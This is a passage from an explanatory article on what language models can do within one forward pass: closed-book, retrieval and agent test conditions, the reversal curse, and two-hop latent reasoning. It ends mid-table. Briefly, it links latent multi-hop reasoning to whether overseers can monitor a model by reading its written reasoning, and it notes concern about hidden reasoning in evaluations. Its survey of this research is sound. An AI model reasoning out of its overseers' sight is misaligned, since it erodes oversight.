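# Whether success with tools undercuts claims about the limits of forward-pass reasoning

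## Four ways to put the same question to a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. The finished model can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. But when it must answer at once, with nothing to consult, it often fails to combine two facts that it can state separately, or to reverse a fact that it learned in one direction. These failures often disappear when the same model can write out its steps, or when it has documents or a search engine. Researchers disagree about what the failures show about the model, and the debate is hard to follow without knowing exactly what each test allows the model to do.

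### How a model produces the next word

A model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on what the model has computed at earlier positions, and a second component then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run of the layers over the text so far, and it produces one token. To write a sentence, the model adds each new token to the text and runs another forward pass. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, current frontier models probably have around 100 layers.

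The layers run in a fixed order, and this limits what a single pass can do. If the model works out something at layer 60, it cannot send the result back to layer 20 within that pass. The result gets back to the bottom of the stack only if the model emits it as a token, which the next pass then takes in as input. (Looped transformers, which send their activations through the same layers several times before a token comes out, loosen this limit.)

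### Where a fact can sit

A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. Its context is its current input, which includes the question, any instructions or documents, and whatever the model has written so far. A fact in an answer can come from either the weights or the context.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained Google's T5 models to answer trivia questions from their weights alone, with no documents. They called this closed-book question answering and compared it to a closed-book exam. On one set of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million weights to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. The task becomes an open-book exam when the system can look things up, and it is easier still when the system receives the right passage along with the question, which the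 field calls reading comprehension.

The usual way to get facts into the context is retrieval, which means fetching stored text and giving it to the model before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, trained a retriever to pick the chunks most relevant to a question, and joined each retrieved chunk to the question. They called the weights "parametric memory" and the document index "non-parametric memory", terms that are still in use.

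A model given text in its context can still answer from its weights. On one benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. An experimenter can find out which source a model is using by planting a false answer in the text. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which the planted word is "Milan". A model that replies "Milan" has taken its answer from the supplied text, since its weights would have given something else.

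A model can also make much better use of a passage in its prompt than of the same passage in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of a small model called nanochat, first closed-book and then with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy jumped at every size when the passage was supplied, even though it came from the model's own training data. The relative gain was smaller for larger models because they had memorised more.

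A low closed-book score may therefore mean only that the model never stored the fact. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text so that they would store few facts. On a standard test of factual recall, a LLaMA model with three billion weights scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymised text. The lower score reflects missing knowledge rather than a failure of reasoning. A fair test of whether a model can combine two facts must first check that it can recall each of them.

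Training can also move information from context into weights, so the border between the two isn't fixed. The method in *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) has a model answer with retrieved evidence in its context, then trains an added memory module so that the model gives similar answers without the evidence.

### One question, four conditions

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses fictional characters in an experiment on chaining facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires chaining these two facts. Hay is the bridge entity, which links the facts but isn't named in the question.

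| Condition | Source of the two facts | Where "Hay" appears |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, immediate answer | Weights | Nowhere in the text |
| Closed-book, chain of thought | Weights | In the model's written steps |
| Relevant text supplied | Context | In the supplied text |
| Agent that searches | Documents it finds | In a search result and the next query |

For the first two conditions, suppose the model learned both facts in training and can state each when asked. In the closed-book test with an immediate answer, the model sees only the question and must reply "Showing" straight away. This is called a no-CoT answer, where CoT stands for chain of thought. Any reasoning has to be latent, meaning that it happens in the activations (the vectors inside the layers) without written steps. To chain the facts, the model must get from "Russ's spouse" to an internal representation of Hay, then use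 that representation to look up a birthplace. Balesni and colleagues point out that if the marriage is stored around layer 20 and the birthplace around layer 10, the forward pass is already past the layer that stores the birthplace by the time it produces a representation of Hay.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes as text before its answer. In the second condition, the model may write one, but the question is still closed-book, so it must recall both facts from its weights. The sample reply in Balesni and colleagues' paper is "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". This sentence takes a dozen or more forward passes. Once a pass has produced the token "Hay", every later pass receives that token as input at the first layer, and looking up Hay's birthplace becomes an ordinary one-fact question. Writing down the intermediate result does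 not help if the model recalls the wrong spouse.

In the version with relevant text supplied, the experimenter also puts the facts into the context, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", usually among other sentences that look relevant but are not. The model's weights then don't need to contain anything about Russ or Hay. The model has to find the sentence about Russ, pick out the name in it, find the sentence that begins with that name, and read off the city. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this is easier because attention can reach both sentences at once. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes an extreme version in which Greenblatt gave a model complete tables for every link in the chain. He notes that the model then needs no knowledge and only has to match strings.

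This third condition has two versions. In one, the model has the passages but must answer immediately, so it still has to link the facts in its activations. In the other, it may also write out steps, so it can link them in text. According to *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), traditional multi-hop benchmarks are open-book and generally don't limit how much a model may search or reason before it answers. They therefore differ from a closed-book no-CoT test in both the access to passages and the freedom to reason in text, and we can't tell from the gap in scores which of the two made the difference.

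In the last condition nobody hands over the right passage. The model is part of an agent, a system that can take actions such as running a search and can act again on what comes back. The standard early design is due to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who gave a model three commands for use with Wikipedia. The first, search, returns the opening five sentences of a named page. The second, lookup, returns the next sentence on that page containing a given string, much like the find function in a browser, and finish submits an answer. Between commands the model writes thoughts. On the Russ question a run might go like this:

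1. The model writes that it needs to find Russ's spouse, and searches for Russ.
2. The page comes back with the sentence "Russ is married to Hay".
3. The model writes that it now needs Hay's birthplace, and searches for Hay.
4. The page comes back with "Hay was born in Showing", and the model submits "Showing".

In Yao and colleagues' formal description of the loop, the agent at step *t* has a context *c*<sub>t</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>), the sequence of observations and actions so far. An action in the outside world produces a new observation. A thought is only added to the context, so that *c*<sub>t+1</sub> = (*c*<sub>t</sub>, thought), without changing anything outside or producing an observation. In both cases, the next forward pass starts from a longer text.

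By the end of the run, both facts and the bridge entity are in writing, so the weights need to supply very little about Russ or Hay. But the model still has to work out that it needs the spouse first, choose a search term, pick out "Hay" as the useful word in five sentences about Russ, and stop when it has the answer. It may spell out some of this in its thoughts, but it still has to produce each thought one forward pass at a time.

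Yao and colleagues also ran a version with the thoughts taken out, in which the model only issues commands. That agent writes no explicit reasoning, but to search for Hay it has to write "Hay", and the query then serves the same purpose as a written step in a chain of thought. An agent can therefore put intermediate results into text even when it isn't told to think aloud. This matters when someone cites an agent's success as evidence of what the underlying model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

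There are also intermediate setups. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) compares a ReAct agent with direct prompting, where the model gets only the question, and with a one-step retriever, which uses the question itself as the query and returns a single paragraph. For the Russ question, that paragraph would most likely be about Russ. It would give Hay's name but not her birthplace, which the model would have to recall from its weights.

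### No written steps is not quite one forward pass

Answering "without chain of thought" is the same as answering "in a single forward pass" only when the answer is one token long, though writers often treat the two conditions as identical. Balesni and colleagues chose names for their people and cities that are single tokens for the Llama 3 model, so "Showing" takes one pass. Had Hay been born in San Francisco, the answer would probably have taken two, and the model would have had "San" as input on the second pass. It could then have made a fair guess at the rest without ever working out who Russ married. Lewis and colleagues saw something similar when their system wrote the title "The Sun Also Rises". A particular retrieved document mattered at the start of the title, but after that the model's weights seemed enough to finish it. In a short answer of several tokens, most of the difficulty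 tends to lie in producing the first.

Extra tokens are a problem when they carry part of the reasoning. The reply "Hay's city, Showing" is only a few tokens long, but it contains the whole chain of thought. Greenblatt therefore marks a reply wrong if anything comes before the answer, except for a few stock openings such as "the answer is", which he strips off. Users cannot turn off reasoning in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he wrote the start of the model's reply himself, marked any response that came back with reasoning as incorrect, and capped the output at 20 tokens. He still thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning made him significantly overestimate that model.

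In many of his runs, Greenblatt also adds filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, and the model must answer immediately after it. According to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, this could help because the layers can do useful computation at the filler positions, and the pass that produces the answer can read the results through attention. Filler placed before the question would not help in this way, since a position cannot attend to later ones. When a reader objected that this was hardly a single forward pass, Greenblatt replied that it still counts as one in the usual sense of the term. That seems right, since the filler lets the model do more work in parallel but adds no sequential layers, and the model does not choose any of the filler. Still, no-CoT scores with and without the 300 filler numbers are measured under different conditions.

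### The two positions

One side of the dispute holds that closed-book failures reveal a deep deficit. On this view, a model that can answer whom Russ married and where Hay was born, but not where Russ's spouse was born, lacks something basic in how it stores or combines what it has learned, even if it can find the answer with a search engine. The other side attributes the failures to the test, which withholds the written steps, documents and tools that a deployed system has. *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025) reports the same objection in a related dispute, in which critics blame "non-agentic evaluations" for the breakdown of reasoning models as tasks grow more complex.

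## The reversal curse as a limit on what training stores

Arguments for a deep deficit often start from a failure involving a single fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" will not automatically be able to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" They used the name "reversal curse" for this failure, in which a model learns "A is B" from its training text but fails on questions that run from B to A. The model doesn't need to combine facts to answer, since one training sentence contains both the question's subject and its answer.

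The shorthand "A is B" can mislead, because reversing a statement can take more than swapping the two names. "Alice's husband is Bob" reverses to "Bob's wife is Alice", with a different word for the relation, and some sentences, such as "a poodle is a dog", do not reverse at all. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse using a proper inverse relation. A test that only swaps the names may count a false statement as the correct answer.

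### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues worked mainly with invented people, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. They used GPT-4 to make up the names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on these facts, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of texts. Thirty facts always had the name first, and thirty always had the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts reverse. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

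The largest model, with 175 billion weights, did well as long as the question ran the same way as the training sentence. For facts with the description first, it named the right person 96.7% of the time when the question gave the description, but it produced the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other. (The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to match word for word than a name.)

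A model could score zero and still have learned part of the link, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the same set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3, and in eleven of them the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. This is the most telling result in the paper because it makes it hard to argue that the model had learned the link but was more likely to output something else.

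"The Reversal Curse" reports several attempts to help the model, none of which worked. The researchers varied the training settings, switched to Meta's Llama-1, enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, and replaced the celebrities with instructions. Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" got more than 80% of the test questions right, while models trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" stayed below 7%, even though the training data included worked examples for 1,000 other questions. The failure does not extend to facts in the prompt. GPT-3 models of every size scored between 96.67% and 100% when the prompt gave the statement in one order and asked for the other.

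The best-known numbers come from a second test, on real people, in which Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked it to name a child of each parent it had named, it answered correctly 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

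The 79% and the 33%, which people often quote side by side, have different denominators. The 79% is over all the parents that the researchers asked about. The 33% is over only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, and it counts a pair as a success if any of ten attempts gave the right name. The fair comparison on those pairs is between 100% and 33%, which is a wider gap than between 79% and 33%.

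The real-world test is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 trained on, and OpenAI may have tuned the model to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could have lowered its score on questions about parents. To check whether such tuning explained the result, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 models that hadn't been tuned this way, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

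### Why learning one direction leaves the other alone

Ordinary training asks a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. When the training text contains "Alice's husband is Bob", the part of the loss (the error that training reduces) that concerns this fact is

−log *p*(Bob | "Alice's husband is").

A training step on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which makes "Bob" more probable after "Alice's husband is". The answer to a later question about Bob's wife depends on *p*(Alice | "Bob's wife is"), which is not part of that loss.

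Bayes' rule connects the two directions: *p*(A | B) = *p*(B | A) × *p*(A) / *p*(B). Anyone who learns that Alice's presence makes Bob's more likely should therefore infer that Bob's presence makes Alice's more likely. But a language model computes each probability from its weights when prompted, rather than deriving one from the other, and next-token training does nothing to keep them consistent.

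Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" may alter the model's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense to alter the representation of B as well, in case a later question starts from B. But the update is "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

The reversal curse can be traced step by step in a very small model. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that, in their setup, amounts to a single table of numbers. The table has a column for each name that can appear in a question and a row for each name that can be an answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. To answer a question about Bob's wife, the model looks in Bob's column.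 Ma and colleagues proved that, after training on the forward facts alone, Alice's entry in that column is the same as every other candidate's. Their proof holds the attention weights fixed and assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors, which isn't true of any real model. Still, it predicts what Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

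### Inverse search and training on reversed text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, independently found the same effect and published within days of Berglund and colleagues. They trained models from scratch, so they controlled every sentence the models saw. The training data gave six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, and every biography opened with the person's name. They asked inverse questions, such as who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. They trained the models on the answers for half of the people and tested them on the other half.

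Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all six facts and asked only for a first name. Writing each biography five different ways, shuffling its sentences, or repeating the full name in every sentence did not help. The result also held for larger models trained on 50 times as many people. Allen-Zhu and Li called this a fundamental limitation of generative models and attributed it to left-to-right training.

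Allen-Zhu and Li's own control experiment suggests a narrower conclusion. When they moved the name from the start of the biography to a later point, so that some of the facts came before it, accuracy rose, even though the architecture and the left-to-right training were the same. As they point out, the question is then no longer an inverse one, because the training text already puts those facts before the name. But the experiment does show that a model of this kind can store a link from the facts to the name, provided that its training text contains one.

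They also tested GPT-4 on text that people nearly always read forwards. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. On one task, finding the Bible verse before a given verse, GPT-4 could get round the problem by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because Bibles on the internet print numbers both before and after the verses, so the model has learned to go from text to number as well as from number to text.

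If the order of the training text causes the reversal curse, training on text in both orders should fix it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, tested this by giving the model every training passage twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing a passage word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which is of little use when the model later has to write the name normally. They therefore tried two methods that preserve more of the original word order. One keeps names intact and reverses the text around them, and the other cuts the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the chunks.

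On Berglund and colleagues' kind of invented celebrities, a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights gave these scores in the untrained direction:

| Fine-tuning method | Name-first facts, asked for the name | Description-first facts, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact helps the model produce names but not descriptions, which the method still scrambles. The random chunks are often long enough to keep a whole description intact. So the training text has to present the answer after the cue, in a form the model could later write out.

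The gains were much smaller when Golovneva and colleagues used the method for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from general text. They trained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten attempts per question, the model trained the ordinary way scored 3.9% and the best model trained with reversal scored 10.4%. The latter also averaged 47.6% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. These models were small and also did poorly on the forward question (naming a celebrity's parent), so the test is weak evidence of what the method would do for a large model.

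Reverse training also left a gap in the biography task. When the reversal kept names intact, models recovered a person's full name from all six facts 99.0% of the time, but from the birth date alone 0.0% of the time. Golovneva and colleagues explain that in a reversed biography the name comes after all the other facts, so the model ties the name to the whole set rather than to any one fact. Even a model trained in both directions cannot be searched by every field, as a database can.

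### Multiple choice and the order of facts

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the failure shows that a model doesn't understand that A and B are the same. They fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities, then asked each question both as an open question and as multiple choice with four options. They scored open answers by how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the reply, and multiple-choice answers as right or wrong. The ranges below cover all six models.

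| Order in training | The question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The models show the reversal curse on the open questions. Surprisingly, the second row shows that models that could hardly ever produce the name from the description picked it out of four options about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Even more strangely, the last row shows that models that had learned facts with the description first could answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" with no help, yet did no better than guessing when the right name was one of four printed options.

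Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' habit of starting from names. When asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, every model wrote a sentence with a name as its subject at least 70% of the time on each question type. If a model has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it can start from each name among the options, recall the matching description, and choose the name whose description fits the question. If it has learned the fact with the description first, starting from the name doesn't help it recall the description. One such model wrote, falsely, that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and chose him. Neither longer training nor added practice questions about other people removed the habit.

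Lin and colleagues take the success in the second row as evidence that models can understand that A and B are the same but lack backward recall. They seem right about backward recall. Their claim about understanding is less secure, because a model that goes from each printed name to its description is using the link in the direction it was learned. The options turn one backward question into four forward ones. We therefore can't tell from multiple-choice scores whether the model has a backward link, and a benchmark made up of such questions would miss the reversal curse for facts stated with the name first.

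### One reversible fact or two separate ones

A model that passes the test after training in both directions might hold one fact that it can use either way, or two facts that happen to agree. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which by comparing ordinary next-token training with two methods that make a model fill in blanks.

The first is the method behind BERT, an older kind of language model that processes a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words from the context on both sides. The second uses an ordinary left-to-right model, here Google's Gemma-3 with four billion weights. Each training example contains a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the same sentence in full. If the blank covers A, the model reads B in the first copy and must then produce A at the start of the second. This trains the model on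 going from B to A, even though no sentence in the data states the fact with B first.

On the invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% in the untrained direction and Gemma trained with blanks scored 45.0%, while Gemma with ordinary training stayed near zero. BERT's score conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that a model of this type could not help because it was bad even at forward recall. But the tests differ considerably. Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch on long biographies, while Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on short facts.

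Their simplest test also bears on the claim that models fail to generalize. It used 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The models trained on 39,800 sequences that gave all but 200 facts in both directions, so the data contained ample evidence that the relations reverse. Both fill-in methods raised the score on those 200 facts to about 100%, but ordinary training left it near zero.

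Coda-Forno and colleagues next changed the fill-in methods so that the models still had to fill in B and the relation, but never A. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. So the improvement comes from practice at producing A, and seeing both sides of the sentence is not enough.

In the models that had passed, the researchers then compared two internal vectors for each of 20 facts, one from just before the model completes the forward statement and one from just before it completes the reverse. The two were far apart. Some distance is expected because the model is about to write a different name in each case, but a single record shared by both directions should have left them closer together than two unrelated facts. The researchers also checked whether a constant shift leads from a forward fact to its reverse, as a roughly constant shift leads from "king"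 to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". A simple classifier could not tell the shift between a fact and its reverse from the shift between two unrelated facts in Gemma, or between two facts about the same entity in BERT.

This points to two separate entries, one for each direction. The evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns and the models were small. Coda-Forno and colleagues say that a more complicated mapping between the two directions could exist. But their result fits the earlier ones, in which models learned the reverse direction when it was included in training.

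Ma and colleagues offer the main evidence on the other side. They set out to get reversal from a left-to-right model without ever training it on the reverse fact. They paired names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on three kinds of question:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

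The test questions had the form "The wife of Bob is?" No training example had Bob in the question and Alice in the answer, yet the model got about half of the test questions right. It got none right after training on the forward facts alone. Ma and colleagues proved that such data is enough for the one-layer model to learn the reversed facts. Training tends towards the simplest table of numbers that fits the data, and once the entries from Alice to Bob, from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob are all positive, the simplest table also has a positive entry from Bob to Alice.

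How far this counts as reversal without reverse data is debatable. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" doesn't mention Bob, but it makes the model produce Alice in response to a phrase that refers to him, which is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to practise producing A. The effect was also fragile. With the plainer item "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversal, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names one token long and 10% for names of three tokens. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. Even so, the model answered questions about couples it had seen in only one direction, which would be impossible if the reversal curse were a "fundamental limitation" in the strict sense.

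### Where the effect stands

Newer models still show the curse when researchers control their training data. The Gemma-3 model that scored near zero came out in 2025, and after ordinary training it performed much like GPT-3 did in 2023. Both recent sets of experiments used small models, but in Berglund and colleagues' tests, the model with 175 billion weights reversed facts no better than the one with 350 million.

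The evidence is thinner for models that the public uses. In *Physics of Language Models*, the conference version of their earlier paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) gave examples in which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed at inverse search in October 2024. They added, without giving figures, that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 failed on the same examples. These examples don't establish failure rates, and the models are now well behind the frontier.

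A score on real celebrities depends heavily on how often the training text mentions the parent first, so GPT-4's 33% should not be applied to a 2026 model. Well-known facts usually appear in both orders somewhere on the internet, as Golovneva and colleagues note, while obscure ones may appear only once or a few times, always in the same order. A developer can therefore raise the score by collecting more text, or by using a model to rewrite existing text in the other order, without changing how the trained model learns from a single sentence. To show that the curse had gone, a developer would need to test the model on new facts it had seen in only one order, because a high score on famous people could come from the added text alone.

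### Whether the limit lies in learning, architecture or inference

Berglund and colleagues describe the curse as a basic failure to generalize beyond the training data. They acknowledge that a language model learns to predict what people write, so one can't directly test whether it has "deduced" anything. But they argue that "A is B" and "B is A" often occur together in ordinary text, and that a good learner would have picked up that pattern and made the second more probable after seeing the first. The rival view is that the curse is a fixable side effect of training in one direction.

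The two views conflict less than they seem to. The fixes work, but most do so by giving the model the missing direction, which a learner that generalized well would not need. Coda-Forno and colleagues' test is hard to explain away, because its 39,800 training sequences gave ample evidence that these relations reverse, and the model trained on them with ordinary next-token prediction still did not apply the rule to the 200 remaining facts. However, Ma and colleagues' result means that the failure comes from the usual combination of data and training method, and that different data can produce at least some generalization.

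The same left-to-right transformers can store the backward link once training puts it there, so the architecture does not prevent it. Ma and colleagues prove that a single layer is enough.

Inference contributes little to the reversal curse. Answering a backward question takes one lookup, so a model does not fail for lack of layers. Extra computation when the question is asked cannot recover a link that training never stored, but it can reach the answer through a link that runs the other way. GPT-4 did this with the verse numbers, and Lin and colleagues' models did it with the printed options. A model might do the same for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by writing out the names of likely actors and recalling each one's mother, though a search engine would make this unnecessary. In each case, the backward link is still missing from the weights.

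The reversal curse is therefore mainly a limit on learning, because the order in which the training text states a fact determines which questions a model can answer directly from memory. It is poor evidence about how much reasoning a model can do in a forward pass, although people often cite it for that purpose. Two-hop questions are a better test because an experimenter can first check that the model can recall both facts in the direction the question requires.

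## Chaining two known facts without writing the steps

Press, Zhang and colleagues gave the failure on two-hop questions a name and a measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it can answer both single-fact questions:

gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts right)

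Suppose a model gets 1,000 two-hop questions and can recall both facts for 600 of them. If it answers 360 of those 600 correctly, its gap is 240/600, or 40%. Some papers instead report the 60% it answered correctly and call it composability. Questions for which the model can't recall both facts don't count, so the measure separates failures to combine facts from missing facts.

A model can get much better at two-hop questions without narrowing its gap. If a larger model knows both facts for 900 of the 1,000 questions and answers 540 of those, it gets 180 more right than the smaller one, and its gap is still 40%. Press and colleagues found that the gap persisted as the models in the GPT-3 family grew, though it narrowed when a model wrote follow-up questions that a search engine could answer. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that accuracy on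 two-hop questions stayed at 1% from GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, to GPT-2 large, with 774 million, even though accuracy on single facts was 93% or 94%.

In newer models the gap does shrink with size, but more and more slowly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's birth year. The gap fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with one billion weights to 39% for the one with 405 billion, and from 74% to 49% in the OLMo 2 family between one billion and 32 billion. It did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Across a wider set of 18 tasks, a Llama model with three billion weights failed to combine the steps in 20% to 100% of the cases where it could do each step alone, depending on the task.

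Some of what the formula counts as a failure to combine facts may have another cause. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer to a single-fact question doesn't prove that the model can reliably recall the fact within a longer question. That study therefore counted a failure only if the model had first passed two checks on the underlying facts. Letting the model write out its steps then repaired 70–75% of the remaining failures, so at least a quarter had some cause other than the lack of written steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap was smaller but still present in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. It was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

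### Right answers without any chaining

The opposite error is to credit a model with chaining facts when it has done something easier. A model could correctly name Yoko Ono as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" without first identifying John Lennon as the performer. Its training data may have included the answer to that exact question, or may have mentioned Ono near the song's title many times. Balesni and colleagues call such cases spurious successes.

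Leaving out part of a question can reveal when a model answers without combining the two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested each model on two shortened versions of every question. They dropped "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", for example, for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of *Imagine* is". This removed about 8,000 to 12,000 questions per model. But a model that fails on the shortened versions might still rely on an association that only the full question triggers.

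In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) filtered their test set, SOCRATES, more strictly. They excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, and cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from a partial match. Models combined facts without written steps about a third as often on SOCRATES as on data that allowed shortcuts.

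What remained depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. The best models reached about 80% composability when the bridge was a country and about 5% when it was a year, as in a question about who hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born. The average for "latent two-hop reasoning" therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. Over the whole set, GPT-4o scored 7.6% when it had to answer at once and 92.8% with a chain of thought, and it almost never failed with steps on a question it had answered correctly without them. With steps, the kind of bridge made little difference. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because the model writes down the bridge entity.

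They also found that larger models improved dramatically with a chain of thought but far less without one, and concluded that adding parameters alone does little for latent reasoning. However, GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its 7.6% is no guide to how a 2026 model such as GPT-6 Astra would perform.

A strict filter doesn't show how the model reached the correct answers that remain. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer using the logit lens, which reads a vector from a middle layer as if it were the model's final output. When the three-billion-parameter Llama model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite appeared first in the middle layers. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, no trace of the director appeared, even on questions it got right. Accuracy was only weakly related to which route the model took (r² = 0.22).

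Whether the direct route from film to year counts as reasoning doesn't matter to a user who just wants the year. But the direct route presumably comes from what the training text contained, so it is weak evidence that the model could chain two facts that had never appeared together in training. The logit lens also misses anything the model encodes in a form unlike its output, so the model may have represented the director without the lens detecting it. According to Balesni and colleagues' review of the field, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found both true two-hop circuits and shortcut ones.

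### The invented couples

Balesni and colleagues avoided these difficulties by inventing the facts. They wanted to know whether models must write out complex reasoning, which matters to anyone hoping to oversee a model by reading its output. Each of their 693 triplets consisted of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. The researchers meant this to teach the models to chain such facts. For the other 243, they included only the single facts in the training data and kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote every question and answer in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training items, and fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

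All four models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without steps, none did better than chance on the held-out questions. For the two models whose probabilities they could inspect, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss after shuffling those cities among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so these models gave the correct city hardly more probability than a city from another question. Similarly, GPT-3 in the reversal experiments gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

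On its own, this looks like proof that language models can't chain facts in their heads. But the researchers then changed how the models came by the facts:

| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop answers without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance level |
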